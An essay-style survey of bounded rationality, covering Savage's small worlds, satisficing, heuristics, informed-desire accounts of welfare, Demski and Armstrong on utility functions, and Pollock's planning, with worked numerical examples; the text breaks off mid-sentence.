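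Learned values can also go out of date. In 1982 the psychologist Christopher Adams trained rats to press a lever for sugar pellets, then made them ill after they ate the pellets elsewhere. Rats with a little training then pressed the lever less, but rats with a lot of training kept pressing about as much as before. An agent that worked out the consequences of pressing the lever each time would have stopped.

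Howitt and Özak see the same difficulty in the problem of saving. To judge a spending rule, a consumer has to know how good the resulting future will be, which is hard to find out without a calculation as elaborate as the one she was trying to avoid. A good value function spares her from repeating that calculation at each decision, but it does not explain how anyone managed it the first time.

### A standard for judging acts

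Bales (1971), in *Act-utilitarianism*, argued that some objections to act-utilitarianism confuse an account of what makes acts right with a procedure for making decisions. One such objection is that if an act-utilitarian stops to compare the results of helping a drowning person and not helping, the person drowns while she is thinking. Deciding first whether to calculate does not help, because she would have to evaluate that choice too, and so on without end. But an account of what makes an act right does not have to be the method for choosing it, just as the quickest way home is the one that takes the least time, though a driver may find it by following the signs.

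Act-utilitarians had already recommended rules of thumb such as keeping promises and helping people in danger. Critics asked how a utilitarian could justify following such a rule in a particular case without first working out the consequences. Bales can answer that the utilitarian does not have to justify it beforehand, because whether she did the right thing depends on the results, even if she didn't predict them.

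Railton (1984), in *Alienation, Consequentialism, and the Demands of Morality*, made a similar distinction. A subjective consequentialist tries to decide by comparing consequences, while an objective consequentialist thinks consequences determine what is right, however the person decides. Railton's example is Juan, who lives apart from his wife Linda much of the time and makes an extra trip to see her when she is depressed. He might have done more good by giving the money for the trip to a charity that digs wells. But if Juan were the sort of person who always made that comparison, he might be a worse husband and do less good over his life. Railton thinks someone committed to producing the best results can have good reason to develop a character that sometimes leads him to act in ways that don't produce them. Eggleston (2014), in *Act utilitarianism*, calls views of this kind indirect utilitarianism.

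Some who separate the standard from the procedure still recommend calculation. Mark Timmons suggested that the right act is the one that would actually have the best results, and that people who do not know which act that is should maximise expected utility. On his view, they may then do the wrong thing but will not deserve blame. Feldman replies that this does not help, because maximising expected utility is at least as hard to carry out as the procedure it replaces.

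He also denies that expected utility is a good test of blame. Suppose a doctor who has been drinking botches his calculations and gives the patient the first bottle he finds in a drawer. By luck, this treatment has the highest expected utility, but he still deserves blame. Another doctor checks her sums twice, but a burst of solar radiation has affected her calculator, so she prescribes a treatment that does not have the highest expected utility. It happens to cure the patient without side effects, and she does not deserve blame. A test based on what people believe about expected utility also seems to fail. Feldman describes a young man who follows his rabbi's advice on a minor religious matter. He has never heard of expected utility, so he has no beliefs about it, yet he seems blameless.

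Feldman's advice varies with the case. Someone who doesn't know what to do might ask an expert, follow conventional morality or, if little is at stake, toss a coin. This fits Bales and Railton quite well, since neither needs a single procedure for making decisions. Feldman's objection is strong against Timmons, but it does not show that the best results are the wrong standard.

Separating the two still leaves a problem. Mulgan (2007), in *Practicality*, summarises the traditional complaint that if we have no idea what would make people happiest, we have no idea what utilitarianism tells us to do. Bales can deny that this makes utilitarianism false, but a person who accepts the theory still has to choose what to do. If she wants to follow the procedure that tends to have the best results, she needs to know which one that is. This is often easier to find out than the value of a single act.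 A hospital can follow a thousand patients whose doctors used a checklist and a thousand whose doctors did not. But it will probably count deaths and complications over a few months or years. It cannot compare the two procedures by all their effects on the rest of history, which is the comparison the standard requires.

### Can there be a duty to do what one cannot identify?

If a person ought to do only what she can, a standard that no one can meet may not apply to people. In an example from the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a ten-ton truck has pinned Abe to the ground. Beth cannot lift it, so it seems wrong to say that she ought to, although she may well have a duty to call for help. The philosopher Paul Thagard applied the same principle to reasoning. He thought rules of inference should not demand more than human psychology allows.

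Jill's situation is not quite like Beth's, because one of drugs A and C will cure John completely and Jill can prescribe either. So in a sense she can do the best thing, even though she cannot tell which drug will cure him. The philosopher Frances Howard-Snyder doubted that this sense is enough. A chess beginner is physically able to make every move needed to beat Anatoly Karpov, the former world champion, but we would not normally say that the beginner can beat him.

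Southwood and Wiens's *"Actual" does not imply "feasible"* offers a reason for taking Howard-Snyder's side. People sometimes defend an ambitious political proposal by pointing out that the abolition of slavery once seemed infeasible too. Southwood and Wiens reply that something can happen by a fluke without having been feasible. If the same is true of individual acts, choosing the right drug is not feasible for Jill, even if she happens to do it. A defender of the objective standard can answer that "ought" requires only that the act be open to the agent, and that choosing the right drug is open to Jill in a way that lifting the truck never was to Beth.

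Others deny the principle, at least for beliefs. Richard Feldman (a different philosopher from Fred Feldman) and Earl Conee argue that evidence can support a conclusion that a person is psychologically unable to accept. The encyclopedia gives the example of a mother, Belinda, whose evidence shows that her son is guilty of a crime. She cannot bring herself to believe it, but many people would still think she ought to. Feldman and Conee also mention teachers whose standard for an A is beyond most of their students. This example is weaker because some students do meet the standard, and a standard that no one could meet, such as proving that 0 = 1, would be unreasonable.

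Much of this disagreement comes from using "ought" for two purposes. People sometimes use it to say which option is best, and sometimes to tell a person what to do or to justify blaming her if she doesn't. Jill can agree that the curing drug is the best option while thinking it would be absurd to order her to prescribe "whichever one works". "Ought implies can" is convincing as a limit on orders and blame, but much less so as a limit on what is best, since Beth's strength doesn't affect whether it would be good if someone lifted the truck.

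### Getting closer to an ideal

Perhaps people can't consider every consequence of their choices but should come as close as they can. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares this idea with physics, where students first learn how objects move without friction. No one can check all of their beliefs for consistency, but a thoughtful adult checks more of them than a small child does, and seems more rational for it. In the same way, a person who considers more of the consequences of her choices might seem closer to the ideal.

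The comparison with physics has a weakness. Physicists see adding friction as an improvement because it makes their predictions more accurate, but philosophers often treat the ideal reasoner as the final standard and don't think adding human limits would improve it. There may also be no single ideal to approach. John Pollock argued that we can't define the best plan in a way that lets us expect one to exist. If every plan could be improved, a planner may be able to keep doing better without approaching a best plan.

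Even when there is a best plan, following part of it may be worse than not following it at all. The best plan for the worker is to train and then take the apprenticeship, for a total of 14. If she trains but then takes casual jobs, she gets 8, which is less than the 12 she would get if she kept working instead of training. In 1956, the economists Richard Lipsey and Kelvin Lancaster proved a general result of this kind, known as the theory of the second best. If an economy cannot meet one of the conditions for the best outcome, it may do better by departing from some of the others as well.

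More foresight can also lead to worse choices. Suppose a tenant can stay in her flat, which is worth 2 a month to her, or move to another. The new flat would be worth 1 in the first month because of the cost of moving, 10 in the second, and −20 in the third, when the landlord raises the rent and she can't leave.

| Months she considers | Total for staying | Total for moving | Her choice |
|---|---|---|---|
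| 1 | 2 | 1 | Stay |
| 2 | 4 | 11 | Move |
| 3 | 6 | −9 | Stay |

Someone who looks one month ahead chooses correctly, but looking two months ahead leads to the wrong choice. The numbers here are invented, but around 1980 the computer scientist Dana Nau showed that the same thing happens in some games, where a program that searches further ahead chooses worse moves. In chess, searching further usually helps.

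A defender can reply that we should measure closeness to the ideal by results. The worker who gets 12 is then closer to the ideal than the worker who gets 8, even though her plan looks less like the best one. But this makes the idea that closer is better true by definition, so it no longer supports the advice to think more like an ideal agent. Whether a person would benefit from considering more consequences depends on which ones she adds and what she would do with them.

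### What a fully informed adviser would want

If the model's purpose is to define what is good for a person, it does not have to give advice. People often want things that turn out to be bad for them, so it is natural to think that their good is what they would want if they knew more. Richard Brandt developed this idea in 1979, calling a desire rational if it would survive "cognitive psychotherapy", his term for repeated, vivid exposure to all the relevant facts.

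Peter Railton gave the idea a different form in two 1986 papers, reprinted in *Facts, Values, and Norms* (2003). His character Lonnie is travelling abroad, feels ill and wants a glass of milk. He is dehydrated but doesn't realise it. Milk would be hard to digest and make him feel worse, while water would help. Railton imagines Lonnie-Plus, a version of Lonnie who knows everything about his body and circumstances and makes no mistakes in reasoning. Lonnie's good is what Lonnie-Plus would want Lonnie to want, which here is water.

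Railton had good reason to ask what the adviser, Lonnie-Plus, would want for Lonnie rather than for himself. Lonnie-Plus has no use for a map of the city because he already knows the way, but he can take account of Lonnie's ignorance without sharing it, and so want Lonnie to have the map he needs.

On this account, a person's good can depend on whole histories that she could never list or compare. Something can be good for Lonnie without his consulting Lonnie-Plus, just as a drug can cure a patient who doesn't understand her illness. Feldman's objection that Jill has never thought about most of the possible outcomes doesn't apply, because the account is based on what she would want if she had thought about them.

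David Sobel, in 1994, and Connie Rosati, in 1995, doubted that any adviser could know enough to compare two lives properly. It seems the adviser would have to know what each life is like from the inside. Facts about a convent's timetable do not reveal what it is like to spend forty years there as a believer. Sobel considered an adviser who lives all the possible lives in turn, but remembering the earlier lives would change the later ones. In his example, someone who remembered living other lives could not experience what it is really like to be an Amish person who does not know what other ways of life the wider society offers.

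Sobel then imagined that the adviser forgets each life before beginning the next, and remembers them all at the end. The adviser can then experience each life as it would really be, but still has to compare the memories from some point of view. An atheist with the believer's memories may regard her prayers as wasted time, even though she remembers them as the best part of her day. Rosati argued that what a person can appreciate depends on her character, and that fully appreciating different lives can require incompatible characters. If the adviser's character were unlike the real person's, it would also be unclear why the real person should care what the adviser wanted.

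One reply is that this asks too much of the adviser. People can learn a good deal about experiences they haven't had from friends, novels and their own imagination, and a doctor can know that a disease is bad without having had it. This reply works well for cases like Lonnie's, where the person would feel better or worse but keep the same tastes. It is less convincing when a choice would change the person's tastes.

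A second reply gives up the single point of view and uses several. The believer, the atheist and others could each compare the lives, and a person's good would be whatever most of them preferred. But their preferences may not add up to a ranking. Suppose there are three viewpoints and three possible lives:

| Viewpoint | Best life | Middle | Worst life |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Nun | Parent | Explorer |
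| B | Parent | Explorer | Nun |
| C | Explorer | Nun | Parent |

Two of the three viewpoints rank a nun's life above a parent's, two rank a parent's above an explorer's, and two rank an explorer's above a nun's. The majority ranking is therefore circular, which violates transitivity.

Replacing full information with slightly more than the person has now might help, and everyday advice often works this way, but the added information can mislead. If Lonnie learned only that he was dehydrated and that milk is mostly water, he would want the milk even more. He also needs to know that he would have trouble digesting it, and in general nobody can be certain that the next fact wouldn't reverse the answer again.

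The most promising reply is to accept that some lives cannot be ranked. Lonnie-Plus can still prefer water to milk, and an early and painful death is still worse than a long and happy life from nearly every viewpoint. The account would then determine what is good for a person in many ordinary choices, but not when she is choosing between a convent and a family and would come to see each life differently once she was living it. A defender who replies this way has to give up the completeness that von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem requires.

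## Evaluating a simplified picture of the world

Someone choosing between two cars usually considers their prices, their looks and perhaps the local weather. She does not compare two complete histories of the universe, and she may have no preference between them. Several philosophers and economists therefore define preferences over simplified descriptions like hers. These models are easier to apply, but their users must explain when the simplified comparison is reliable.

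### Savage's two proverbs

On page 16 of his book, Savage contrasts the proverb "Look before you leap" with "You can cross that bridge when you come to it". Taken to its extreme, looking before leaping would mean considering every possible policy for the rest of one's life, in minute detail, and choosing one now. Savage calls this "utterly ridiculous" because the task is so far beyond human ability, not because the person might regret her choice. He thinks nobody could plan even a picnic this way.

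Savage still built his theory on the proverb "look before you leap." He took "cross that bridge when you come to it" to mean artificially confining attention to a small world, a simplified problem whose possibilities a person can examine in advance. Within that world, she can apply the theory in full. Savage could not formulate rules for choosing a small world. He thought the choice might be a matter of judgment and experience, on which people agree a good deal in practice.

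He did explain how to make a small world. It ignores some differences between states but leaves no state out. If a cook cares only about the one brown egg in a dozen, the state "the brown egg is rotten" covers 2¹¹, or 2,048, states of the whole dozen, because each of the other 11 eggs may be good or rotten.

This difference matters in another of Savage's examples. A woman going on a picnic with friends can afford to buy a bathing suit or a tennis racket beforehand, but not both. Suppose the picnic has a 0.3 chance of being at a lake and will otherwise be in a park (the figure is invented).

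| | At the lake | In the park | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bathing suit | 10 | 0 | 3 |
| Tennis racket | 2 | 7 | 5.5 |

If she pictures only the lake, she buys the suit, but once she also considers the park, the racket is better. If she then forgot the location and remembered only the two averages, she would still choose the racket. So a coarse description does no harm if its values are accurate averages, but people who simplify may picture one typical case instead. In Savage's own view, the mistake is to treat owning a racket as a consequence, when the consequences are really experiences, such as a pleasant swim, or being stuck on the sand with a useless racket while everyone else is in the water.

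### Why accurate averages may not be enough

Savage returned to the problem with the example of a man called Jones, who can buy a sedan, buy a convertible or keep his thousand dollars. How good each choice turns out to be depends on other events. The convertible is worth more if Jones gets a long holiday somewhere warm, and he would buy neither car if he expected an illness in the family to leave him short of money. Savage concluded that what people treat as a sure consequence in a "small world" is usually an act with uncertain results in the "grand world", which includes everything.

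This can distort probabilities. Suppose Jones can choose one of two free tickets. One wins a convertible if his firm moves him to California, and the other wins it if the firm does not. Jones thinks the chance of a move is 0.4. The convertible is worth 10 to him if he moves and 4 if he stays, so the California ticket is worth 0.4 × 10 = 4 and the other is worth 0.6 × 4 = 2.4. He takes the California ticket. An economist who assumed the car had a fixed value would conclude that Jones thought the move more likely than not. Under that assumption, the probability that fits his choices is 4 ÷ (4 + 2.4) = 0.625.

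Jones's choices among such tickets could satisfy all of Savage's postulates, provided the small world also included enough coin tosses to meet a technical condition. Nothing in them would reveal the mistake. Savage called a small world of this kind a pseudo-microcosm. In a true microcosm, the probabilities that fit the person's choices are the same as in the grand world. This requires the average difference in value between any two prizes, f and g, to be the same whichever small-world event B occurs:

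E(f − g, given B) = E(f − g)

The condition is plausible when someone draws numbered tickets from a drum, because the number drawn does not normally affect how much Jones would enjoy a car. It fails for the move to California. Savage thought there was little danger of being misled by a pseudo-microcosm, but he admitted that his condition "seems incapable of verification without taking the grand world much too seriously".

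### Possibilities the person has not considered

Jones at least knew he might move. Grant and Quiggin (2008), in *Bounded rationality and small worlds*, ask when a person can safely choose while unaware of some possibilities. They compare her best choice in the small world with what she would choose if she were aware of every relevant possibility but still uncertain which would happen.

They give two conditions that together are enough for the choices to agree. One is that her utility has the form

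total utility = u + v + kuv

where u is the utility of the part of the outcome she considers, v is the utility of the rest, and k is a constant for which 1 + ku and 1 + kv are always positive. The other is that the events she considers are statistically independent of the ones she does not. If k is zero, the two utilities simply add up and she does not need independence. Otherwise, the formula can be rearranged as

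1 + k × total utility = (1 + ku)(1 + kv)

When the two factors are independent, the average of their product equals the product of their averages. The part she ignores then multiplies every option's score by the same positive number, so it cannot change which option is best.

Utility takes this form if the outcomes are sums of money and the person's wealth does not affect which gambles she would accept. Grant and Quiggin mention a homeowner in Houston who can buy flood insurance. Suppose that she wants to minimise her average penalty, which is 1 if she loses nothing and doubles with each $10,000 she loses. Insurance costs $5,000. Without it, she has a one-in-ten chance of losing $20,000 to a flood. She later realises that she also has a one-in-ten chance of losing her job, which would cost her another $20,000.

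| What she considers | Average penalty with insurance | Average penalty without insurance |
|---|---|---|
| Floods only | 1.41 | 1.30 |
| Floods and an unrelated job loss | 1.84 | 1.69 |
| Floods and a job she would lose only in a flood | 1.84 | 2.50 |

A woman decides against flood insurance without considering that she might lose her job. This is the right choice if her job has nothing to do with floods, but she should buy the insurance if she works at a harbour that would close after a flood. The job loss is equally likely and equally costly in both cases, so we cannot judge from the size of a risk whether it is safe to leave out. And if she would be more willing to take risks when richer, even an unrelated possibility, such as an inheritance, could change her choice.

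Grant and Quiggin call their conditions "quite stringent". If the conditions hold, an adviser who lists more possibilities only gives her more to calculate, but if they fail, mentioning the harbour could save her from a bad decision. She cannot easily check whether they hold, because she would have to consider the job she has not thought of. But she may have learned from experience that her lists are usually incomplete. Grant and Quiggin suggest that people like her may need other models of choice or rules of thumb, such as the precautionary principle.

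### Binmore on large worlds

Binmore (2017) argues in *On the Foundations of Decision Theory* that economists are wrong to treat Savage's theory as the only rational way to make every decision. He compares them to people who find that the angles of a small triangle on the ground add up to 180 degrees and assume the same holds for a triangle covering much of the earth.

His argument concerns where probabilities come from. In the usual account, Alice starts with probabilities and revises them by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for taking account of evidence. Binmore thinks Savage had something like the reverse in mind. Alice imagines every course of events she might observe and asks what she would believe after each. Her answers will probably conflict, so she adjusts them, according to how confident she is in each, until they are consistent. She has a set of probabilities from which Bayes'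 rule will give the right answers only once she has done this. Savage himself revised his answers to some choices between gambles after learning, in an encounter with the economist Maurice Allais, that they were inconsistent.

Alice can finish this work only if she can examine all the possibilities beforehand. In *Making decisions in large worlds*, Binmore calls a world small if this is always feasible. In a large world, something she never properly considered may happen, and she may have good reason to revise her beliefs in ways that Bayes' rule doesn't allow. For example, she might think event E more likely than event F, then change her mind after learning something that would be true in either case. Bayes' rule never permits this, but it seems reasonable if the news makes her notice something about E that she had overlooked.

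Binmore's reading of Savage goes beyond the passage about the proverbs, which concerns planning and does not mention reconciling imagined future beliefs. He relies partly on Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa's 1957 summary of Savage's views. His argument does not depend on this reading, though, because Alice cannot have checked her beliefs against a possibility she has not considered.

Bayes' rule is harder to replace. Binmore proposes that after a surprise, Alice should keep her probabilities for the events she had already considered and give new events a range of probabilities. He illustrates the range with an urn that holds 10 red balls and 20 others, which are black or white in an unknown proportion. Red has a probability of one third, while white could have any probability from 0 to two thirds. He would judge a bet by averaging the two ends of the range. An ordinary average gives white one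 third, the same as red. Binmore finds a geometric average more attractive, but here it gives white a weight of 0, which seems too cautious, since as many as 20 of the 30 balls may be white.

Most people asked about this urn would rather bet on red than on black, which many economists take as evidence against expected utility theory even in a tiny world. Binmore replies that participants may suspect the experimenter of manipulating the draw, which would make their world large. When he and two colleagues reduced this suspicion, they found very little aversion to the unknown colours. But he concedes that expected utility theory predicts choices reasonably well only if experimenters also exclude participants who fail some other test of rationality.

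### Desirabilities without complete worlds

Jeffrey and Bolker's theory is well suited to small worlds because it assigns values to propositions and doesn't need complete histories. The value of a proposition, called its desirability, is the same however the person divides up the ways it could be true. Joyce (2000), in *Why We Still Need the Logic of Decision*, calls this property partition invariance and argues that people need a theory with this property for the small-world decisions they actually face. Buying the bathing suit was worth 3 when the woman distinguished only the lake from the park. Suppose she now divides the lake into a warm day, with probability 0.2 and value 12, and a cold one, with probability 0.1 and value 6. The total is still 0.2 × 12 + 0.1 × 6 + 0.7 × 0 = 3. She can use whatever level of detail suits her, whereas Savage's formula is sure to be right only if the outcomes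 specify everything she cares about.

But if she had valued the suit at 10 because she pictured only the lake, thinking about the park would show her that her numbers conflicted. The theory would not determine which number she should change, so she would still need the judgment and experience that Savage thought necessary for choosing a small world.

The theory also makes it harder to infer beliefs from preferences. Suppose someone thinks sun and rain are equally likely and gives them desirabilities of 1 and −1. A result of Bolker's implies that her preferences would fit equally well with probabilities of 0.75 and 0.25 and desirabilities of 1 and −3. An observer who knew only her preferences could not tell whether she thought rain was as likely as sun and mildly bad, or less likely and much worse. Joyce accepts this and recommends placing separate conditions on beliefs. He adds that theories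 such as Savage's get a unique answer only by assuming that people have preferences over an implausibly rich set of prospects, which might include an act that gives the woman a swim with her friends if they all stay at home.

Using Jeffrey's theory to choose acts can also lead to bad choices. People who see a doctor are more likely to be ill than people who do not, so staying at home might count as good news about one's health, even though staying at home does not improve it. Joyce therefore treats the theory as an account of rational belief and desire, and thinks a theory of choice must also include what acts cause.

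### A utility that no program can compute

Demski (2020), in *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions*, uses Jeffrey and Bolker's theory to argue that a rational agent need not have a utility function that a program could compute from a full description of the universe's physical state. His counterexample is a button. Pushing it on any day is worth 10, and never pushing it is worth −10. We can write each possible future as an endless row of digits, with a 1 on the day of the push and 0 on every other day. A program that finds a 1 can stop and report 10. But however many zeros it has read, the next digit might be a 1, so it can never report −10. No program can compute this utility for every future, although the preference is easy to understand.

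Someone who values propositions can evaluate her future using only the probability that she will ever push the button. Suppose she starts with an even chance of never pushing it. If she does push it, she gives a probability of one half to the first day, one quarter to the second, and so on. Her future is then worth 0 to her. After one day without a push, the probability that she will ever push it falls to one third and the value to −3.3. After three days, the probability is one ninth and the value is −7.8. Pushing is worth 10, so she should do it at once. Demski finds it hard to believe that people have utility functions, even approximately, but easier to believe that "humans have expectations on propositions".

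Vanessa Kosoy, who also works on the theory of rational agents, replied to Demski that a utility function can be about people or other familiar things rather than particles, and that the agent can learn the physics later as a more detailed account of how those things behave. She also doubted that anyone needs utilities like the one for the button, since they may leave an agent with no best policy. For example, if pushing the button on day n were worth 10 − 1/n, it would always be better to wait another day, but waiting forever would be the worst choice.

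Kosoy also changed the example so that valuing propositions does not help. Suppose someone chooses a computer program at random, and a machine pushes the button on day n if the program stops after n steps. We can calculate the chance of a push within any given number of days. But the chance that the button is ever pushed is the chance that a random program ever stops. No program can compute this number, which is known as Chaitin's constant.

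Demski answered that he did not want to rule out any coherent preferences people might have. He thought people might never finish reconciling the different terms in which they value things, such as an economist's talk of markets and a hippie's talk of good energy. Kosoy preferred to treat this as a change in preferences over time, which an observer would have to learn about case by case. Her example shows that evaluating propositions is not always computable. But both her example and Demski's require a future that never ends. If the button stopped working after 1,000 days, a program could read all the digits and give the answer. For people, it matters more that someone can value friendship without describing it in terms of particles, and Demski and Kosoy agree on this.

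### Armstrong's partial preferences

Jeffrey and Bolker's theory requires a person's values to fit together. Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, wanted to start from values that might not, and combine them later into one utility function. A partial preference is a preference between options as someone pictures them in a simple mental model, with everything else left out or held fixed. In *Partial preferences and models* (2019), Armstrong imagines deciding whether to walk or run home. The foreground might include tiredness, health and what passers-by will think. The background includes Sweden's national income and the position of the space probe Voyager 2. He prefers running, in the partial sense, if

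(running, z) is better than (walking, z) for every background z in a reasonable range

He does not need to know the background, but it must be the same on both sides. The range matters because he would reconsider if Voyager 2 were about to land on his head. Armstrong admits that people's ideas of what belongs in the background are "implicit, incomplete, and often wrong". The Houston homeowner who leaves out her job makes this kind of mistake.

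This definition compares only two foreground possibilities, so it cannot express a preference such as "the more people smile, the better". In *Toy model piece #1* (2019), Armstrong replaced it with a preorder, a ranking that is transitive but may leave many pairs of worlds unranked. In simple cases, the ranked worlds form separate chains. He gave neighbouring worlds in a chain utilities two units apart and centred each chain on zero. With four worlds A to D in one chain and three worlds X to Z in another, from worst to best, the utilities are:

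| Chain | Utilities |
|---|---|
| A, B, C, D | −3, −1, 1, 3 |
| X, Y, Z | −2, 0, 2 |

D therefore ranks above Z. A reader pointed out that if X were split into three worlds that differed only in the position of an atom, and the person very slightly preferred one to another, Z would rise to 4 and overtake D. Armstrong replied that each partial preference represents one mental model, in which all the comparisons have the same weight, so such weak preferences would not occur alongside stronger ones. This answers the objection about atoms, but centring the chains still has odd results. If someone thinks that more friends are better, other things being equal, rich lives form one chain and poor lives another. Both chains average zero, so wealth is treated as if it did not matter unless another partial preference compares rich lives with poor ones.

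*Toy model piece #4* (2019) revises the approach further. Armstrong starts with a single change, such as removing one person from the world, and pairs each world x with the world l(x) that results. The preference is that x is better than l(x) wherever the change applies. Repeating the change produces a chain, such as worlds with six people, five people and four people. The pairing must be one to one, and a reader asked how it could express a preference for apples over both bananas and peaches. Two partial preferences could express this, but they would then need to be combined. Armstrong acknowledges that the obvious way of extending the utilities to all worlds does not work when he combines different partial preferences.

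The worlds in this version are also "universes with their whole history". The person has to picture only the change, but whoever builds the utility function must still assign numbers to complete histories. Armstrong's method makes the person's task much easier, but it keeps those histories in the theory, whereas Jeffrey and Bolker removed them.

### How framing affects the picture

The framing of a question can affect which mental model a person forms. If a friend asks the walker whether he wants to be home in time for dinner, he may think about the time and prefer to run. If the friend asks whether he wants to arrive tired and sweaty, he may prefer to walk. Both answers could be sincere partial preferences about the same journey. If an interviewer weighted all such answers equally, asking more questions about time than about comfort could determine the result.

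Some people do respond to framing in this way. Binmore describes a 2016 experiment in which he and his colleagues screened out participants who gave inconsistent answers to questions that differed only in their framing. Researchers can exclude such people when testing a theory of rational choice, but not when trying to find out what those people value.

The friend could ask the walker to consider both time and comfort. This would probably help, but mentioning the walker's bad knee might change his answer again, and eventually he has to stop adding details and go home. A preference that stays the same under several framings deserves more trust than one that appears under a single framing. But nobody can try every framing, and whoever chooses the framings still has some influence over the answer.

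## Good-enough choices, rules of thumb and partial plans

Someone who evaluates a simplified world still looks for the best option in it. Some theorists think she should often stop before finding the best, or choose by a rule that ignores much of what she knows. They think finding the best whole future is the wrong standard for people with limited time and knowledge, who may choose well without attempting it.

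### Selling a house

Herbert Simon, an economist and political scientist, described one such procedure in *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955) and named it satisficing a year later. His main example is a person selling a house, who may have to accept or reject each offer before seeing the next. Artinger, Gigerenzer and Jacobs (2022), in *Satisficing*, summarise the procedure in three steps:

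1. Set an aspiration level, which is the lowest result that would be satisfactory.
2. Search until an option meets that level, and take it.
3. If nothing meets it within a fixed time, change the level and return to step 2.

Suppose the seller begins by asking for at least $18,000 and lowers this by $1,000 after every two offers she rejects.

| Offer | Amount | Lowest price she will accept | Decision |
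|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $14,000 | $18,000 | Reject |
| 2 | $16,500 | $18,000 | Reject |
| 3 | $15,200 | $17,000 | Reject |
| 4 | $15,800 | $17,000 | Reject |
| 5 | $16,300 | $16,000 | Accept |

She gets $200 less than the second buyer offered, but she never had to estimate the chance of a better offer. Simon thought people raise their aspiration level when they easily find satisfactory options and lower it when they do not. A more persistent seller might keep her price and look for buyers in another town.

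The procedure counts both $16,000 and $25,000 as satisfactory, though anyone would rather have $25,000. Simon replied to this objection that the seller may never have to choose between the two, because the offers come one at a time.

In an appendix, he worked out the lowest price a seller should accept each day. It equals what she can expect to get if she does not sell that day and chooses well afterwards. Suppose one offer arrives each week for three weeks, equally likely to be $12,000, $15,000 or $18,000, and she has to take the last. The third week's offer averages $15,000, so in the second week she should refuse $12,000. If she reaches the second week, she can then expect (15,000 + 15,000 + 18,000) ÷ 3 = $16,000, so in the first week she should sell only for $18,000. Her average price is $16,667. If she instead took the first offer of $15,000 or more, she would average $16,333, only 2%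 less.

The best procedure here also uses an aspiration level, but to calculate it, the seller has to know how likely each offer is in every later week. Simon thought real sellers rarely know this and instead adjust their price based on the offers they receive.

The same kind of rule can be best even for someone who knows nothing about the quality of the options in advance. Suppose an employer interviews applicants in random order and cannot call back anyone she has rejected. To maximize her chance of hiring the best applicant, she should reject the first 37% and then hire the next one who is better than all of those. Artinger and colleagues report that other goals, such as hiring a good applicant on average, require a shorter search.

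Simon extended the procedure to options with several features. A person comparing jobs can set one standard for salary, another for climate and another for how pleasant the work is. She does not have to decide how much salary a better climate is worth, so her preferences need not be complete. But if she applies the standards strictly, she will turn down a job at twice the salary because the commute is a minute too long.

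Satisficing can also shorten a search through future moves. Simon estimated that the next sixteen moves from the middle of a chess game could be played in about 10²⁴ ways. In the two positions he tried, he needed to examine fewer than 100 of them because he could stop once he found a good move.

According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a car buyer who sets her aspiration level too low will buy the first car she sees, but working out the right level may be as hard as finding the best car. People with enough practice can avoid this calculation. Artinger and Gigerenzer found that nearly all the online used-car dealers they studied started with a high price and cut it at fixed intervals until the car sold. Dealers with more competitors nearby cut their prices sooner, which suggests that they had adapted the rule to local conditions. Dealers can learn from many sales, but someone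 selling her only house has to guess a standard or borrow one from other people.

### When ignoring information helps

Simon's seller uses little information because she has little. The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer goes further, claiming that ignoring information can help even when it is free and easy to use. *Homo Heuristicus* (Gigerenzer and Brighton, 2009) describes cases in which simple rules of thumb, or heuristics, predict more accurately because they use less information.

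One such rule is take-the-best. To guess which of two houses is worth more, a person first compares them on the feature that has been the most reliable guide, perhaps location. If one house has the better location, she picks that house and ignores everything else. If the locations are equally good, she moves on to the next feature. Artinger and colleagues describe a test on 20 data sets, on subjects from school dropout rates to property prices. Take-the-best predicted new cases better than multiple regression, a statistical method that weighs all the features together, even though regression fit the data it was built on more closely.

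Thorstad and Mogensen (2020), in *Heuristics for clueless agents*, explain such results by dividing a method's expected error into three parts:

expected squared error = irreducible error + bias² + variance

Irreducible error comes from chance, and no method can remove it. Bias is how far the predictions are off on average. Variance is how much the predictions would change if the method learned from a different sample. A method that uses more information usually has less bias but more variance, because it also fits chance patterns in the sample.

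Suppose a woman has moved to a new flat and wants to predict her commute. She knows that the average commute in her city is 30 minutes. Hers averages 34, though she does not know this, and single trips vary with a standard deviation of 8 minutes. If she predicts 30, her prediction has a bias of 4 minutes and no variance. If she uses the average of her own trips, her prediction has no bias, but its variance is 64 divided by the number of trips.

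| Trips so far | Bias² + variance, using the city average | Bias² + variance, using her own trips |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16 | 64 |
| 2 | 16 | 32 |
| 4 | 16 | 16 |
| 16 | 16 | 4 |

Until she has made four trips, she predicts her commute better from the city's average than from her own. She could do better still by combining the two. After two trips, giving her own average a third of the weight would reduce the error to 10.7. But to choose that weight, she would need some idea of how much her commute was likely to differ from the city's average.

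Simple rules can beat complicated methods that overfit small amounts of data, but they do not beat a perfect reasoner who starts with the right assumptions. This is a reason to change the advice we give people, but perhaps not the theory of rationality. Karlan (2020) takes this view, arguing that ideally rational advisers would tell us to use heuristics and that we can explain why heuristics succeed without a radically new account of the norms of reasoning.

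Gigerenzer and others call their approach ecological rationality. *Studies in Ecological Rationality* (Hertwig, Leuker and colleagues, 2022) defines it as the view that a rule's success depends on how well it fits the environment, so no rule is rational or irrational in itself. The fit depends partly on the amount of data, as it did for the commuter, and partly on how predictable the outcome is.

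The philosopher Kim Sterelny doubted that simple rules would work against competitors: "Catching a ball is one problem; catching a liar is another." For example, a buyer who knows that a dealer cuts his prices every month can wait. Hertwig and colleagues answer that even the standard solution from game theory is sure to be the best reply only if the opponent also follows it, and people often do not.

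### Plans that leave most things open

It is also hard to identify a best plan, because any plan can be extended with another errand. In *Against Optimality*, John Pollock imagines an office robot that has to deliver a document to one of two offices. Delivering it to office 1 is worth 10, and delivering it to office 2 is worth 8. But if recharging the robot's battery is worth 5, delivering to office 2 and then recharging is worth 13, which is better than delivering to office 1 alone. Delivering to office 1 and recharging is better still, at 15, until another errand is added to the office 2 plan. Pollock concludes that a plan of limited scope will almost never be better than all its rivals.

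Pollock argues that people sometimes have to plan apparently separate tasks together, so the robot cannot simply ignore the battery when it compares the offices. For example, someone with a ton of gold, a ton of silver and a one-ton truck needs to compare two trips with a single overloaded trip. A plan for the robot's entire existence would already include every errand, but nobody could make one, because it would have to cover every situation.

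Pollock's alternative is locally global planning. A person's master plan consists of all the plans she has adopted but not yet carried out. She judges a new plan by how much it would improve the master plan:

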